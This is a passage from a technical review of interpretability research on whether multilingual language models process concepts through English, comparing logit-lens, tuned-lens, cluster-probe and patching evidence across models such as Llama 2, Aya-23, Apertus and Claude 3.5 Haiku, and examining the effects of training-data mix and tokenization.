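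Wu and colleagues found similar effects in code and images. After a comma in a Python list, the lens often showed "and" in the middle layers of Llama 2, which would continue an English sentence but is a syntax error in Python. When they gave LLaVA, a model that processes both text and images, a picture of a single color, the nearest token to the hidden states was the English name of that color in over 20% of cases in some layers. They also gave Chameleon, another such model, pictures with two colors and replaced the hidden states for one color with a vector made from English color words. They report that this reliably changed which colors the model named.

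These experiments show that English vectors can affect how the models process sums and pictures, which have no language of their own. They are weaker evidence that the space is neutral between languages. The researchers did not try to steer the sums with French or Chinese number words, so the results also fit a model that represents numbers and colors in an English-centered way.

### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

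Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) extends the evidence to a closed commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers train a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active for something recognizable, such as smallness. They trace how the features influence one another and the output.

Researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness. Other features, which track the language of the prompt, determined which word the model produced. The researchers identified some parts of this network as multilingual. Of the 27 features in those parts, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the researchers' simplified diagrams for all three. The three computations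 are therefore similar but not identical.

The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- **The operand.** They replaced the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt.
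- **The language.** They replaced the features that detect the language of the text, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

The synonym features had to be six times as active as they were in the English prompt. An intervention this strong could work even if the model ordinarily relied on other features as well, so the experiment is less informative about normal processing. However, the model switched from opposites to synonyms at about the same strength in all three languages, roughly four times the normal level. If the operation were specific to English and the model could use it only indirectly for French and Chinese, one might expect those languages to need a stronger intervention.

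One sentence is a small sample, so the researchers also compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. They measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. In the middle layers, translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs did, while the features in the first and last layers were largely specific to each language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Claude wrote the translations, which may follow the English more closely than human translations would and so increase the overlap.

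Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked again at English and French and found that the overlap in features grows with the length of the text. To check whether longer texts just produce more accidental matches, they compared the overlap in the first sentences of translated paragraphs with the overlap in the last. The last sentences shared more features, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they shared fewer. They infer that the model builds a richer understanding of a text as it goes along, and describe the result as preliminary. If they are right, experiments with single words could underestimate how much of its processing a model shares between languages.

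English still has a special role in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for largeness often connect more strongly to "large" and "big" than to their counterparts in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific output features. English quotation marks work partly by suppressing features that would otherwise promote the French word and inhibit the English one. The researchers describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of its findings may be artifacts of the tools.

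### Neurons that every language needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, dispute the assumption that models think in English. They note that some models now do better on certain tasks in other languages than in English, which would be surprising if English were a necessary intermediate step. To investigate, they looked for the parts of a model that matter for all languages.

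They examined 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They define a neuron as a single row or column of a model's parameter matrices. A neuron counts as related to a language if setting it to zero changes the model's output vector by more than a threshold for every sentence in that language's sample. Neurons related to all six languages count as shared, and a language's other related neurons count as exclusive to it. Each group makes up about 0.3% of a model's neurons.

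The researchers then switched off each group and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They computed the importance of shared neurons for a language ℓ as the damage per shared neuron relative to the damage per exclusive neuron:

$$\text{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta \text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta \text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

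A value of 1 means that the two kinds of neuron matter equally. The value was close to 1 in the first Llama and in Qwen 1.5. In newer models such as Qwen 2.5, switching off the shared neurons did far more damage in every language than switching off the exclusive ones, often by several orders of magnitude. Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons also rose from one generation of a model to the next, as results on multilingual tests improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons have become language-agnostic and support a form of abstract thought.

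The size of the effect is partly a result of the measure, because perplexity grows exponentially with a model's average prediction error. More importantly, a neuron can matter for all six languages without having anything to do with concepts. For example, it might help the model track positions in a text or keep its hidden states at a normal size.

The researchers' training experiment partly addresses this objection. They continued training Llama 3.1 8B on general text but updated only its exclusive neurons. Its score on math problems in five languages other than English rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points, but fell by 0.6 when they updated random neurons instead. One would expect this if the shared neurons already reasoned well and the model was weak at handling particular languages. But it doesn't show that the shared neurons are neutral between languages. If a model converted every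 question into English before answering it, the neurons that did the English reasoning would be essential for all six languages, so they would count as shared.

### How far the two views conflict

The averaging test has the same limitation. If the shared part $z_C$ matched the English concept, as it might for the Japanese pumpkin, averaging would preserve it as well as it would preserve a language-neutral concept. The experiment is evidence against a separate concept for each language, but few defenders of the English-centered view hold that position.

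Wu and colleagues' results for Baichuan-2 and BLOOM are harder to reconcile with the idea that models literally route through English, since a model can have similar hidden states for translations without using English in its middle layers. But these results do not show what happens in a model trained mostly on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* varied the share of English in training to study its effect on shared representations.

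The findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest one way both sides could be right. If a shared feature is connected more strongly to the English word than to the French one, the logit lens will tend to decode it as English, because the lens skips the later layers that would select French. The feature could still respond equally to "small" and "petit". This would explain why Wendler and colleagues found English words in the Llama models even if the models' concepts are not English, but nobody has shown that those models work this way. It would not as easily explain why English steering vectors worked better in Schut and colleagues' tests.

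Both views allow for some languages having less access to the shared space than others. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found almost no excess sharing of concepts between languages in GPT-2, which OpenAI trained mainly on English, and more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models. It concludes that sharing between very different languages depends heavily on training. In EuroLLM, Körner and colleagues found that how well a language aligns with the shared space depends on how much of the training text is in that language. The model largely failed to translate Swahili and Welsh, which its developers had left out of the training text, but did fairly well with Cantonese, probably because it resembles Mandarin.

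In most models, Quechua, Yoruba and Māori are closer to the Swahili and Welsh end of this range. Estonian and Finnish each made up around 1% of EuroLLM's four trillion training tokens, or about 40 billion. That is more than 400 times the amount of Quechua, Yoruba or Māori text that was probably in Llama 2's training data. A model could therefore have a concept space that French and Chinese share, but often fail to map Yoruba words to it.

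The views therefore conflict only if the English-centered one means that models convert other languages into English, not just that the shared space lies closer to English. For users, that distinction may matter less than whether the shared concepts follow English meanings. Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared space. If so, sharing would make the biases worse, because a concept learned mostly from English text would shape answers in every language that uses it.

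## The view that the answer depends on the probe

The first two views rest partly on methods of reading hidden states, and different methods can assign different languages to the same state. Bayazit and colleagues therefore treat latent language as a measurement problem. They applied three probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, and found that the probes often disagreed. The logit lens, which Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues relied on, found by far the most English.

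### Three ways to assign a language

Two of the probes turn a hidden state into words and then identify the language of the words. One is the logit lens. The other is the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It adjusts the hidden state before applying the output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_j(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_j h + b_j)$$

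Each layer *j* has its own matrix $A_j$ and vector $b_j$. Training fits both to the model's final output and leaves the model unchanged.

The cluster probe does not produce words. Bayazit and colleagues ran up to 100 texts per language through a model and, at every layer, fitted a Gaussian distribution (a bell-shaped cloud of points) to each language's hidden states. Together, the clouds form a Gaussian mixture model. The probability that a new hidden state *h* belongs to language ℓ is then

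$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the center of the language's cloud and $\Sigma_\ell$ describes its spread. A hidden state deep inside the Turkish cloud and far from the others gets a probability near 1 for Turkish, whatever words one could decode from it.

Suppose that, for a question in Turkish, the logit lens gives English a probability of 0.6, Turkish 0.3 and French 0.1 at some layer, while the cluster probe gives Turkish 0.8. Dominance is the highest probability a probe gives any language, so it is 0.6 for the lens and 0.8 for the cluster probe. The lens result counts as a pivot because its top language differs from the prompt's, and the pivot rate is the share of prompts for which this happens. Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language,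 so this question would lower it.

### Llama 2, Aya-23 and Apertus

Bayazit and colleagues first applied the logit lens to prompts with a known answer, like the flower prompt. They left out translations into or out of English but still counted English words that appeared in the middle layers. They also tested the models on exam questions in ten languages other than English. The table compares three models of similar size, including Apertus, an open model from Swiss research institutions. The accuracy figures come from a related set of questions in 44 languages.

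| Model | Accuracy on exam questions | Logit lens on translation prompts | Pivots on exam questions, cluster probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English often stays probable across layers | to English and to other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | English weaker | to English, in a limited range of layers |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | English weakest, target language rises earliest | almost all to languages other than English |

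The models show less English as they get better at other languages, but accuracy does not measure how much English a model was trained on. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.9%, well above Aya-23, but the logit lens still showed a lot of English in it. Llama-2-7B did barely better than GPT-2 (26.2%), so its results on the exam questions come from a model that could not answer most of them.

Because ordinary text has no single correct next word, the researchers decoded short continuations from the middle layers for the exam questions and had a language identifier label them. The logit lens gave English much more weight than it had on the translation prompts, while the tuned lens and the cluster probe mostly favored the language of the question. The gap was widest in the third quarter of the layers in models such as Llama 3.1. There, the logit lens still produced a lot of English after the cluster probe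 had begun to consistently favor the question's language. The probes agreed more closely in Apertus, although the cluster probe sometimes favored an unrelated language over the correct one.

For a given model and probe, the results changed little between subjects, or between the base model and the version trained further to follow instructions. In published training snapshots of Apertus and of OLMo-2, a mainly English model, the cluster probe and the logit lens rarely agreed at any stage between 210 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues cannot determine which probe is right.

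### Why the probes disagree

**The logit lens responds only to what lies along word vectors.** If a hidden state is the sum of a concept and a language, $z_C + z_\ell$, then for Turkish, $z_\ell$ may lie largely in directions that no word vector shares. The lens would then miss $z_\ell$ and return the word closest to the concept. The cluster probe would detect $z_\ell$ because it uses nearly all directions.

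The lens also leaves out what the later layers add to the hidden state, although the model's real output depends on those additions. Belrose and colleagues point out that this distorts the reading if later layers add something similar to every hidden state. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average word probabilities under the lens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the difference between a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family was 0.0068 bits. The lens works better on some models, including GPT-2, but in BLOOM it often returned the input token instead of a plausible next word. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues, using the lens, found no dominant language in BLOOM's middle layers.

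**The lens favors languages whose words are single tokens.** A hidden state that represents "flower" can lie close to the vector for the token "flower". If a language splits its word for flower into three fragments, the lens can show only the first, which also begins many unrelated words, so its vector is unlikely to point toward flowers in particular. Fragments are also hard to assign to a language, so *LinguaMap* (2026) rebuilds whole words before identifying the language. Bayazit and colleagues kept words like "photographier", which Wendler and colleagues had dropped, so one probability can count toward both English and French. But fragments cannot explain all of the results, because English also gained weight on the exam questions, where several tokens were decoded and the whole continuation was labeled.

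Wendler and colleagues did not use the tuned lens because it may hide an intermediate step through English. Patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 contain both the output language and the concept, so the tuned lens could use its learned matrix to combine the two and produce 花 from a state that the logit lens decodes as "flower". Finding Chinese with the tuned lens is therefore weak evidence that the state was not English-like. The tuned lens does reflect the model's computation in one respect, since Belrose and colleagues found that the directions that matter most to its predictions also tend to matter to the model's output.

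The cluster probe is biased in the opposite direction. Each cloud comes from many texts on different subjects, so the concepts largely average out, and the Turkish cloud differs from the French one mainly in the language part $z_\ell$. The probe could then assign a Turkish question to Turkish even if every concept in it followed English. This would explain how the lens can give an English result and the cluster probe a Turkish one for the same hidden state without either being a mistake.

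### Language in every layer

Martins and Dunn also avoided decoding. They took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the hidden states of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers. They then computed the center of each language and checked which center each sentence was closest to. In layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the center of their own language. The language clusters overlapped somewhat more in layer 8 than in layer 16.

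They also trained a simple classifier on about a million sentences to identify 200 languages from the hidden states of a single layer. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed and false identifications and is 1 when there are none, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Many of these are languages the model hardly knows, since it officially supports only eight. The first layer does almost no processing, so the high score there suggests that the classifier relies heavily on the tokens a sentence contains. The classifier's score was perfect for Thai, the only language in the collection written in Thai script, and about 0.76 for Hindi, which shares its script with several others.

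A sentence's distance from a language's center can reflect more than its language. Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that read the same in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). In layer 8, 77% of these sentences were closest to the Portuguese center. In layer 16, 68% were closest to the French center, as were 97% of the sentences whose context made them clearly Portuguese. Martins and Dunn nevertheless conclude that the model leans toward Spanish. The centers came from parliamentary speech and the test sentences from the news, and this difference may have mattered more in the last layer than the language did. The clouds in Bayazit and colleagues' cluster probe could mislead in the same way.

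### English words in French order

If a model translated German into French by way of an English sentence, its middle layers should show English word order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tested this with Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B (a later Cohere model) and mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mixture of languages. In one set of prompts, the models were translating phrases like "I saw the red apple" and had reached the point where the next word is either the noun or the adjective. When Llama 3 translated into French, which puts most adjectives after the noun, the logit lens showed "apple" in the middle layers. When it translated into German, the lens showed "red". The words were English but followed the word order of the target language. In mGPT, the lens showed no English.

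The researchers then used patching to find out when the model settles each part of the answer. The model was translating "the green car" into French and had written "J'ai vu la" (I saw the), so the next word should be "voiture" (car). They replaced its hidden states with those from a prompt asking for "the red chair" in Dutch, which puts the adjective first:

| Layer copied in Llama 3 | Likeliest next word | What changed |
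|---|---|---|
| up to 13 | "voiture" (French, "car") | nothing |
| from 14 | "verte" (French, "green") | word order |
| from 17 | "groene" (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| from 19 | "rode" (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and concept |

Word order changed first, then language, then concept in eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence type. In the ninth, Llama 3 on sentences with a subject, verb and object, word order and language changed at the same layer. The separate effect on word order is small. Averaged over language pairs, the probability of a word reflecting a change in word order alone rose by at most 0.10, and by at most 0.02 in mGPT.

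The paper concludes that English anchors the concepts but not the syntax. This fits Schut and colleagues' finding that articles and prepositions rarely appeared in English first, and it counts against the idea that a model writes an English sentence internally and then translates it.

### Japanese in Aya-23

Schut and colleagues looked only for English in Aya-23, but in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) looked for 13 languages. They applied the logit lens to the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. For each of 54 word-translation tasks, they added up the probabilities of all synonyms of the answer in each language and tracked the totals across the layers.

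When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, Japanese words appeared in layers 20 to 27. Llama 3.1 showed mainly English until the end, and the Chinese version of Llama 2 showed mainly Chinese. Trinley and colleagues report that Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama 3.1 in eight of the 13 languages, but they name only seven of the eight. The output language affected the middle layers more than the input language did, with significant changes in 12 of the 13 languages, compared with seven for the input language.

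Trinley and colleagues interpret the Japanese words as a sign that Aya-23 draws on related languages, but Japanese and Chinese share many characters. 花 means "flower" in both, so a lens that returns it does not identify the language. The researchers acknowledge that some overlap probably remains in their data. For this reason, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of models that reason in Japanese, reports only English and non-English tokens. The finding that English remained the strongest language in Aya-23's middle layers is more secure. Bayazit and colleagues' cluster probe also found a temporary shift toward English in this model, which makes it less likely that the English comes from decoding alone.

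### Tests that do not decode words

Defenders of the first two views can reply that their best evidence comes from interventions. If a researcher changes a hidden state and the model writes something different, the result does not depend on which word lies closest to that state. Dumas and colleagues also read hidden states using the model's own later layers. They inserted the last hidden state of the German-to-Italian prompt into a prompt that only repeats words, such as "king king", and let the model continue. The results supported their patching experiment's findings about the layers from which the concept is available.

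Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, apply this approach to whole sentences. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the last hidden state of the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and examined only the model's final output. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence, which could carry the output language but not the right content.

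In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying either a matching or an unrelated state started to make the model write in English at about layer 16. From layer 17, copying the matching state also improved the content, but copying the unrelated state did not. On a four-choice reading test, copying the matching state raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while copying an unrelated state left it near the 25% expected from guessing. Switching the output from Khmer to Chinese or Hindi required copying at layers 22 to 24 and worked for fewer than half of the sentences. The researchers found the same sequence in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and infer that models first turn to English by default, then settle on the content, and later settle on the language of the answer.

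The copied states that produced English came from prompts that asked for English, so they do not show what a model does in its middle layers when it has to answer in Khmer. The evidence for the final stage is also weak. Its position in the three models was located using closely related pairs, Norwegian with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. In Gemma, copying changed the language of only 6 to 7% of outputs for these pairs, compared with 0 to 3% without it. Dumas and colleagues and *Separating Syntax from Language* both found that the language is settled before the concept. Interventions avoid the problems of decoding, but their results still depend on the choice of prompts, languages and positions.

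### Which claims survive

Schut and colleagues' estimate that models route 50 to 70% of words through English is the claim most vulnerable to this view. It measures what the logit lens can decode, and Bayazit and colleagues' results suggest that other probes would have found less English in the same hidden states. The better performance of English steering vectors does not depend on any probe. Wendler and colleagues' more cautious claim that the middle layers of Llama 2 are closer to English word vectors than to Chinese ones also holds up, because the lens measures exactly that. The cluster probe also found some pivots to English in Llama 2.

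The evidence for shared concepts is less affected, since patching and averaging do not involve decoding the middle layers. But the stronger idea that these layers contain no trace of a particular language does not hold. Martins and Dunn could identify the language everywhere in their model, which is compatible with Dumas and colleagues' sum $z_C + z_\ell$ but not with a middle stage in which only $z_C$ remains.

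The probes provide little evidence about low-resource languages. None of the 27 languages that Bayazit and colleagues studied has very little text. If a model splits most Yoruba or Quechua words into fragments, the logit lens can seldom return a whole word in those languages, so English would be expected in the middle layers whether or not the model worked in English. The cluster probe needs only about 100 texts per language, which exist for Quechua, Yoruba and Māori, but it could identify a language that the model does not understand. Qian and Scherrer's method needs no decoding, and they included Kashmiri, which Gemma translates into very poorly. When the model was supposed to write Kashmiri, almost any copied state made it switch to another language, whether or not the state came from the same sentence.

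## Whether the training data makes the space English

If the English in the middle layers comes from the training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should show less of it. Wu and colleagues' results for Llama, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM fit this prediction, but those models also differ in many other ways. Later studies that control for more of these differences suggest that the language mix has a large effect on which words the logit lens decodes from the middle layers, and a much smaller one on whether languages share those layers at all.

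### Three models for Japanese

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on mostly Japanese text. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese text.

The researchers applied the logit lens to translation, repetition and cloze tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, they chose 166 words that the two languages write differently, such as "principle" (原則 in Japanese, 原则 in Chinese). They also measured the probability of whole words instead of first tokens, by feeding each word to the model one token at a time and multiplying the probabilities that the lens gave its tokens.

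| Model | Training text | Latent language when the answer is Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens: 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2's text, then 100 billion tokens: 90% Japanese, 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens: half English, half Japanese | mainly Japanese |

Only about 4% of Swallow's training text across both stages was Japanese. That was enough for Japanese to appear in its middle layers, perhaps because the Japanese text came last.

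Both Japanese models used Japanese and English as latent languages. When LLM-jp answered in Chinese, the lens gave more probability to Japanese words than to English ones, and when it answered in French, the lens gave more to English. In Swallow, both languages appeared in every task, usually with more English. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the language of its answer.

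But the models' token lists also differ. Llama 2 has 32,000 entries and breaks many Japanese characters into pieces that mean nothing alone, while Swallow has 43,176 entries and LLM-jp has 96,867. A word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the lens can show a Japanese word more easily in the two Japanese models, whatever their hidden states represent. This could explain some of the Japanese in Swallow, but it less easily explains why English almost disappeared from LLM-jp when that model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

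### Eight models and four languages

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language they tested an English-centered model that its developers had trained further and a model trained on a balanced mix from the start.

On cloze tasks, the further-trained models showed some of their new language in the middle layers, but most still relied mainly on English. The balanced models used their own language from early on and showed very little English. Lucie-7B, a balanced French model, sometimes gave more weight to English, which the researchers attribute to words that French and English spell the same way. The Arabic models are the most informative because Arabic shares no script with English, Chinese or Japanese.

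The training mix also affected some answers. In the 2024 study, the researchers asked the three Japanese-capable models in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan, which is April (四, "four"). In Llama 2's middle layers, the lens showed "nine", for September, when American schools start, and 四 appeared only in the last layers. In Swallow, "nine" appeared at one layer, and in LLM-jp it did not appear. For the 2025 study, they wrote 49 such questions, replaced the country's name with "our country" and looked for both the local and the American answer. Asked about Japan's longest river, the English-centered model first produced something closer to the Mississippi, and its final answer was still wrong.

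The appearance of "nine" is better evidence of English influence than English words alone, since September is the American answer in any language. But this evidence still depends on the lens, which may show "nine" because the number is strongly associated with school in Llama 2's training text, even if the model was never about to give it as the answer. Llama 2 had learned the Japanese date, since it produced 四 ("four", for April) in the end.

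### Small models with and without English

The eight models differ in developer, token list and amount of training. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* removes most of these differences by training its own models. The main ones have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, follow the GPT-2 design, and were trained on about 3.5 billion tokens of web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. One more model was trained without English, on equal shares of the other four languages.

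All the models use the same list of 119,547 tokens, which the researchers built from equal amounts of text in the five languages, so the list cannot explain any difference between the mixes. The researchers also trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, which they had translated into all five languages.

To see what the layers share, they broke each model's activity into features, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then scored how multilingual each feature is. If $A_\ell(f)$ is the number of text snippets in language ℓ on which feature *f* is active, the score is the entropy of its distribution over the five languages:

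$$p_\ell(f) = \frac{A_\ell(f)}{\sum_{\ell'} A_{\ell'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f)\,\log p_\ell(f)$$

Dividing by log 5 keeps the score between 0 and 1. A feature active only on French text scores 0, one equally active on French and English scores 0.43, and one equally active on all five languages scores 1. For each layer, the researchers averaged the scores, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

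In every 12-layer model, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell toward the output. The curve looked the same with 90% English as with 20%, and in the model that had learned no English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, a small commercial model. They conclude that a shared middle is "a fundamental architectural property" and does not require English dominance.

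### Does the architecture produce the sharing?

The model trained without English still had shared representations for French, German, Arabic and Chinese in its middle layers. This is strong evidence against the version of the English-centered view in which languages share representations there only because each has to pass through English.

The experiment does not show that the sharing is "architectural". The researchers varied the text but kept the 12-layer design the same, so they showed that sharing persists when the training mix changes, but not what causes it. The only models they trained with a different design had four layers. These lacked the pattern and had similar scores in all layers, but they had also learned from different text. GPT-2, which has the same basic design as the 12-layer models but learned mostly from English, showed almost no excess sharing in *Beyond Linear Concepts*,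 so the text probably matters as well. A more cautious reading is that this architecture allows languages to share layers, and that training on several languages leads them to do so.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also reports that the language mix of the training data changes the shared space. As the English share of the text rose from 20% to 90%, the overlap between English-specific features and features specific to another language rose from about 77% to 84%. The paper concludes that the sharing is "partly driven by training data composition", with English as the point on which the other languages converge. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the snippets on which it is active are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its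 snippets were split exactly evenly between them, so overlaps of about 80% should be impossible.

The mixes are also less skewed towards English than those of commercial models. Even in the 90% English mix, each other language made up 2.5% of the text, or one token for every 36 in English. In Llama 2's training text, English documents probably outnumbered those in Quechua, Yoruba or Māori by about 18,000 to 1 or more. The experiment therefore shows that a language can be processed in the shared layers when it makes up 2.5% of the text, but not whether this holds at around 0.005%. The models are also small, and the researchers say that larger ones may develop mechanisms that theirs lack.

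A high entropy score means that a feature responds to several languages, but it doesn't show which language's distinctions the feature follows. In the model with 90% English, a "heart" feature that followed the English meaning but was also active on the Arabic, French and Chinese words would score close to 1. In the model with 20% English, the researchers found Arabic features that connect "qalb" (heart) with an older sense of change or transformation, a connection that English lacks. They take this as a sign that the model recovered the history of the word. It is a single example, but it shows that shared middle layers can still contain links specific to one language.

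Even the model trained without English may have learned something from English, because web pages in French, German, Arabic and Chinese include translations from it. The TinyStories models were trained only on translated stories, so changing the mix of languages changed the language of the stories but not their content.

### Why the models still do worse outside English

If languages share the middle layers, it is puzzling that models answer better in English. The researchers looked for causes by following individual prompts through the models, and by training the models further on one language and recording which features changed.

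One prompt asked for the opposite of "men" in each language. Where a model answered correctly, a group of features for men and women was active. When 90% of the training data was English, this group was missing in the languages where the model failed, and the model tended to copy "men" from the prompt. In Arabic, the group appeared only when the English share was 50% or lower. The researchers then strengthened the men-and-women features, weakened the copying features and got the correct answer. Because they tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked, the result shows that the model could produce the answer with this intervention, but it is weaker evidence that the missing group normally causes the mistake.

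Further training on Arabic, Chinese or German had the largest effect on the last layers, where features turn shared content into words of one language. This suggests that a model's difficulty with a language comes more from moving between that language and the shared layers than from the shared layers themselves.

Tokenization is the main difficulty in getting text into the shared layers. The balanced token list still splits an average Arabic word into 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English. The Arabic splits also preserve less meaning. English "reading" becomes "read" and "ing", both of which mean something, while the Arabic for "the radar" becomes "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The researchers rated 89% of Arabic tokens as meaningless fragments, compared with 58% of English ones. The first layers, up to about layer 3, therefore have to put words back together before processing their meaning,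 and the signal that reaches the shared layers is weaker. When the model with 20% English in its training data was given sentences to complete, such as "Football, cycling, baseball are all", it failed only in Arabic, and strengthening the relevant features corrected the answer.

Dividing the token list fairly did not fix this. Each of the five languages needed nearly the same number of tokens per word with the shared list as with a list built for that language alone, with ratios between 0.96 and 1.06. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the structure of Arabic words, which combine several meaningful parts that the usual method of building token lists tends to cut across. They tested only that method, so a list that keeps those parts whole might do better.

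### Whether closeness to English predicts accuracy

A shared space could still favor English if a model answers correctly only when a question's hidden state is close to that of its English version. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, tested this on individual questions. They used multiple-choice tests with parallel translations, including Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly in English and split them by whether it also answered them correctly in translation.

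One of the three measures compares the hidden states of a story with two different endings, in French and in English. For example, a French story begins "Je suis un chat" (I am a cat) and can end with "Miaou" or "Ouaf" (woof). The question counts as aligned if the hidden state of each French version is closer to that of its own English translation than to that of the English version with the other ending. In Llama 3.1 8B, alignment was higher for questions that the model got right in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. The 33 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from 11 pairs of language and test, each measured in three ways.

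Next they patched the hidden state of the English question into the failed run. Italian had 148 such failures on Belebele, and patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of them. Patching in the state of an unrelated English question with the same correct letter corrected 41.2 percentage points fewer. The middle layers of the English run thus contain information specific to the question that the Italian run lacked.

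This supports the idea that mistakes come from hidden states that miss the right place in the shared space, but it does not show that the place is English. The researchers patched only from English, and only from questions that the model had answered correctly in English, which selected for states that represented the question well. Patching from a correct Spanish run might repair an Italian mistake just as well. Ravisankar and colleagues did not measure alignment between other languages, and they note that all their tests were originally in English. They also warn that forcing a model's states toward English could erase knowledge that exists only in the local language.

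Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning seem to show the same pattern. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that these models' predictions develop across the layers in much the same way whatever the language, and broadly as they do in English. They interpret this as a sign of an English-centered reasoning pathway, though a neutral shared space would also produce this similarity.

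*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) is sometimes relevant to this question, but it measures whether a model keeps to one latent language from layer to layer, not how close its representations are to English. To disturb the latent language of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and LLM-jp-3, the researchers filled up to the whole length of the prompt with text about Japan, China or English-speaking countries. They expected accuracy to fall as consistency fell. For questions about geography and culture, the correlation between inconsistency and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98, depending on the model and the languages. Each correlation rests on only five data points, and Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 answered almost no Japanese or Chinese questions correctly in any condition. The study therefore gives little reason to think that switching latent languages harms a model.

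Mixing in some English often helps with tasks that do not depend on culture. *LinguaMap* tested Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, a set of exam questions. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in another language, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.5%, but the share of answers in the right language fell from 45.2% to 8.4%.

Results differ for questions about a particular culture. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* compared Japanese models on math problems and on questions about Japan. Further training on Japanese raised the scores of one version of Llama 3.1 8B from 53.2% to 60.0% on math problems in Japanese, and from 30.7% to 58.3% on Japanese quiz questions. The paper also estimated the computation used to train each model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens it was trained on. Math and general exam scores rose with the logarithm of the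 total computation. Scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used for Japanese text alone, so each tenfold increase in that computation added roughly the same number of points.

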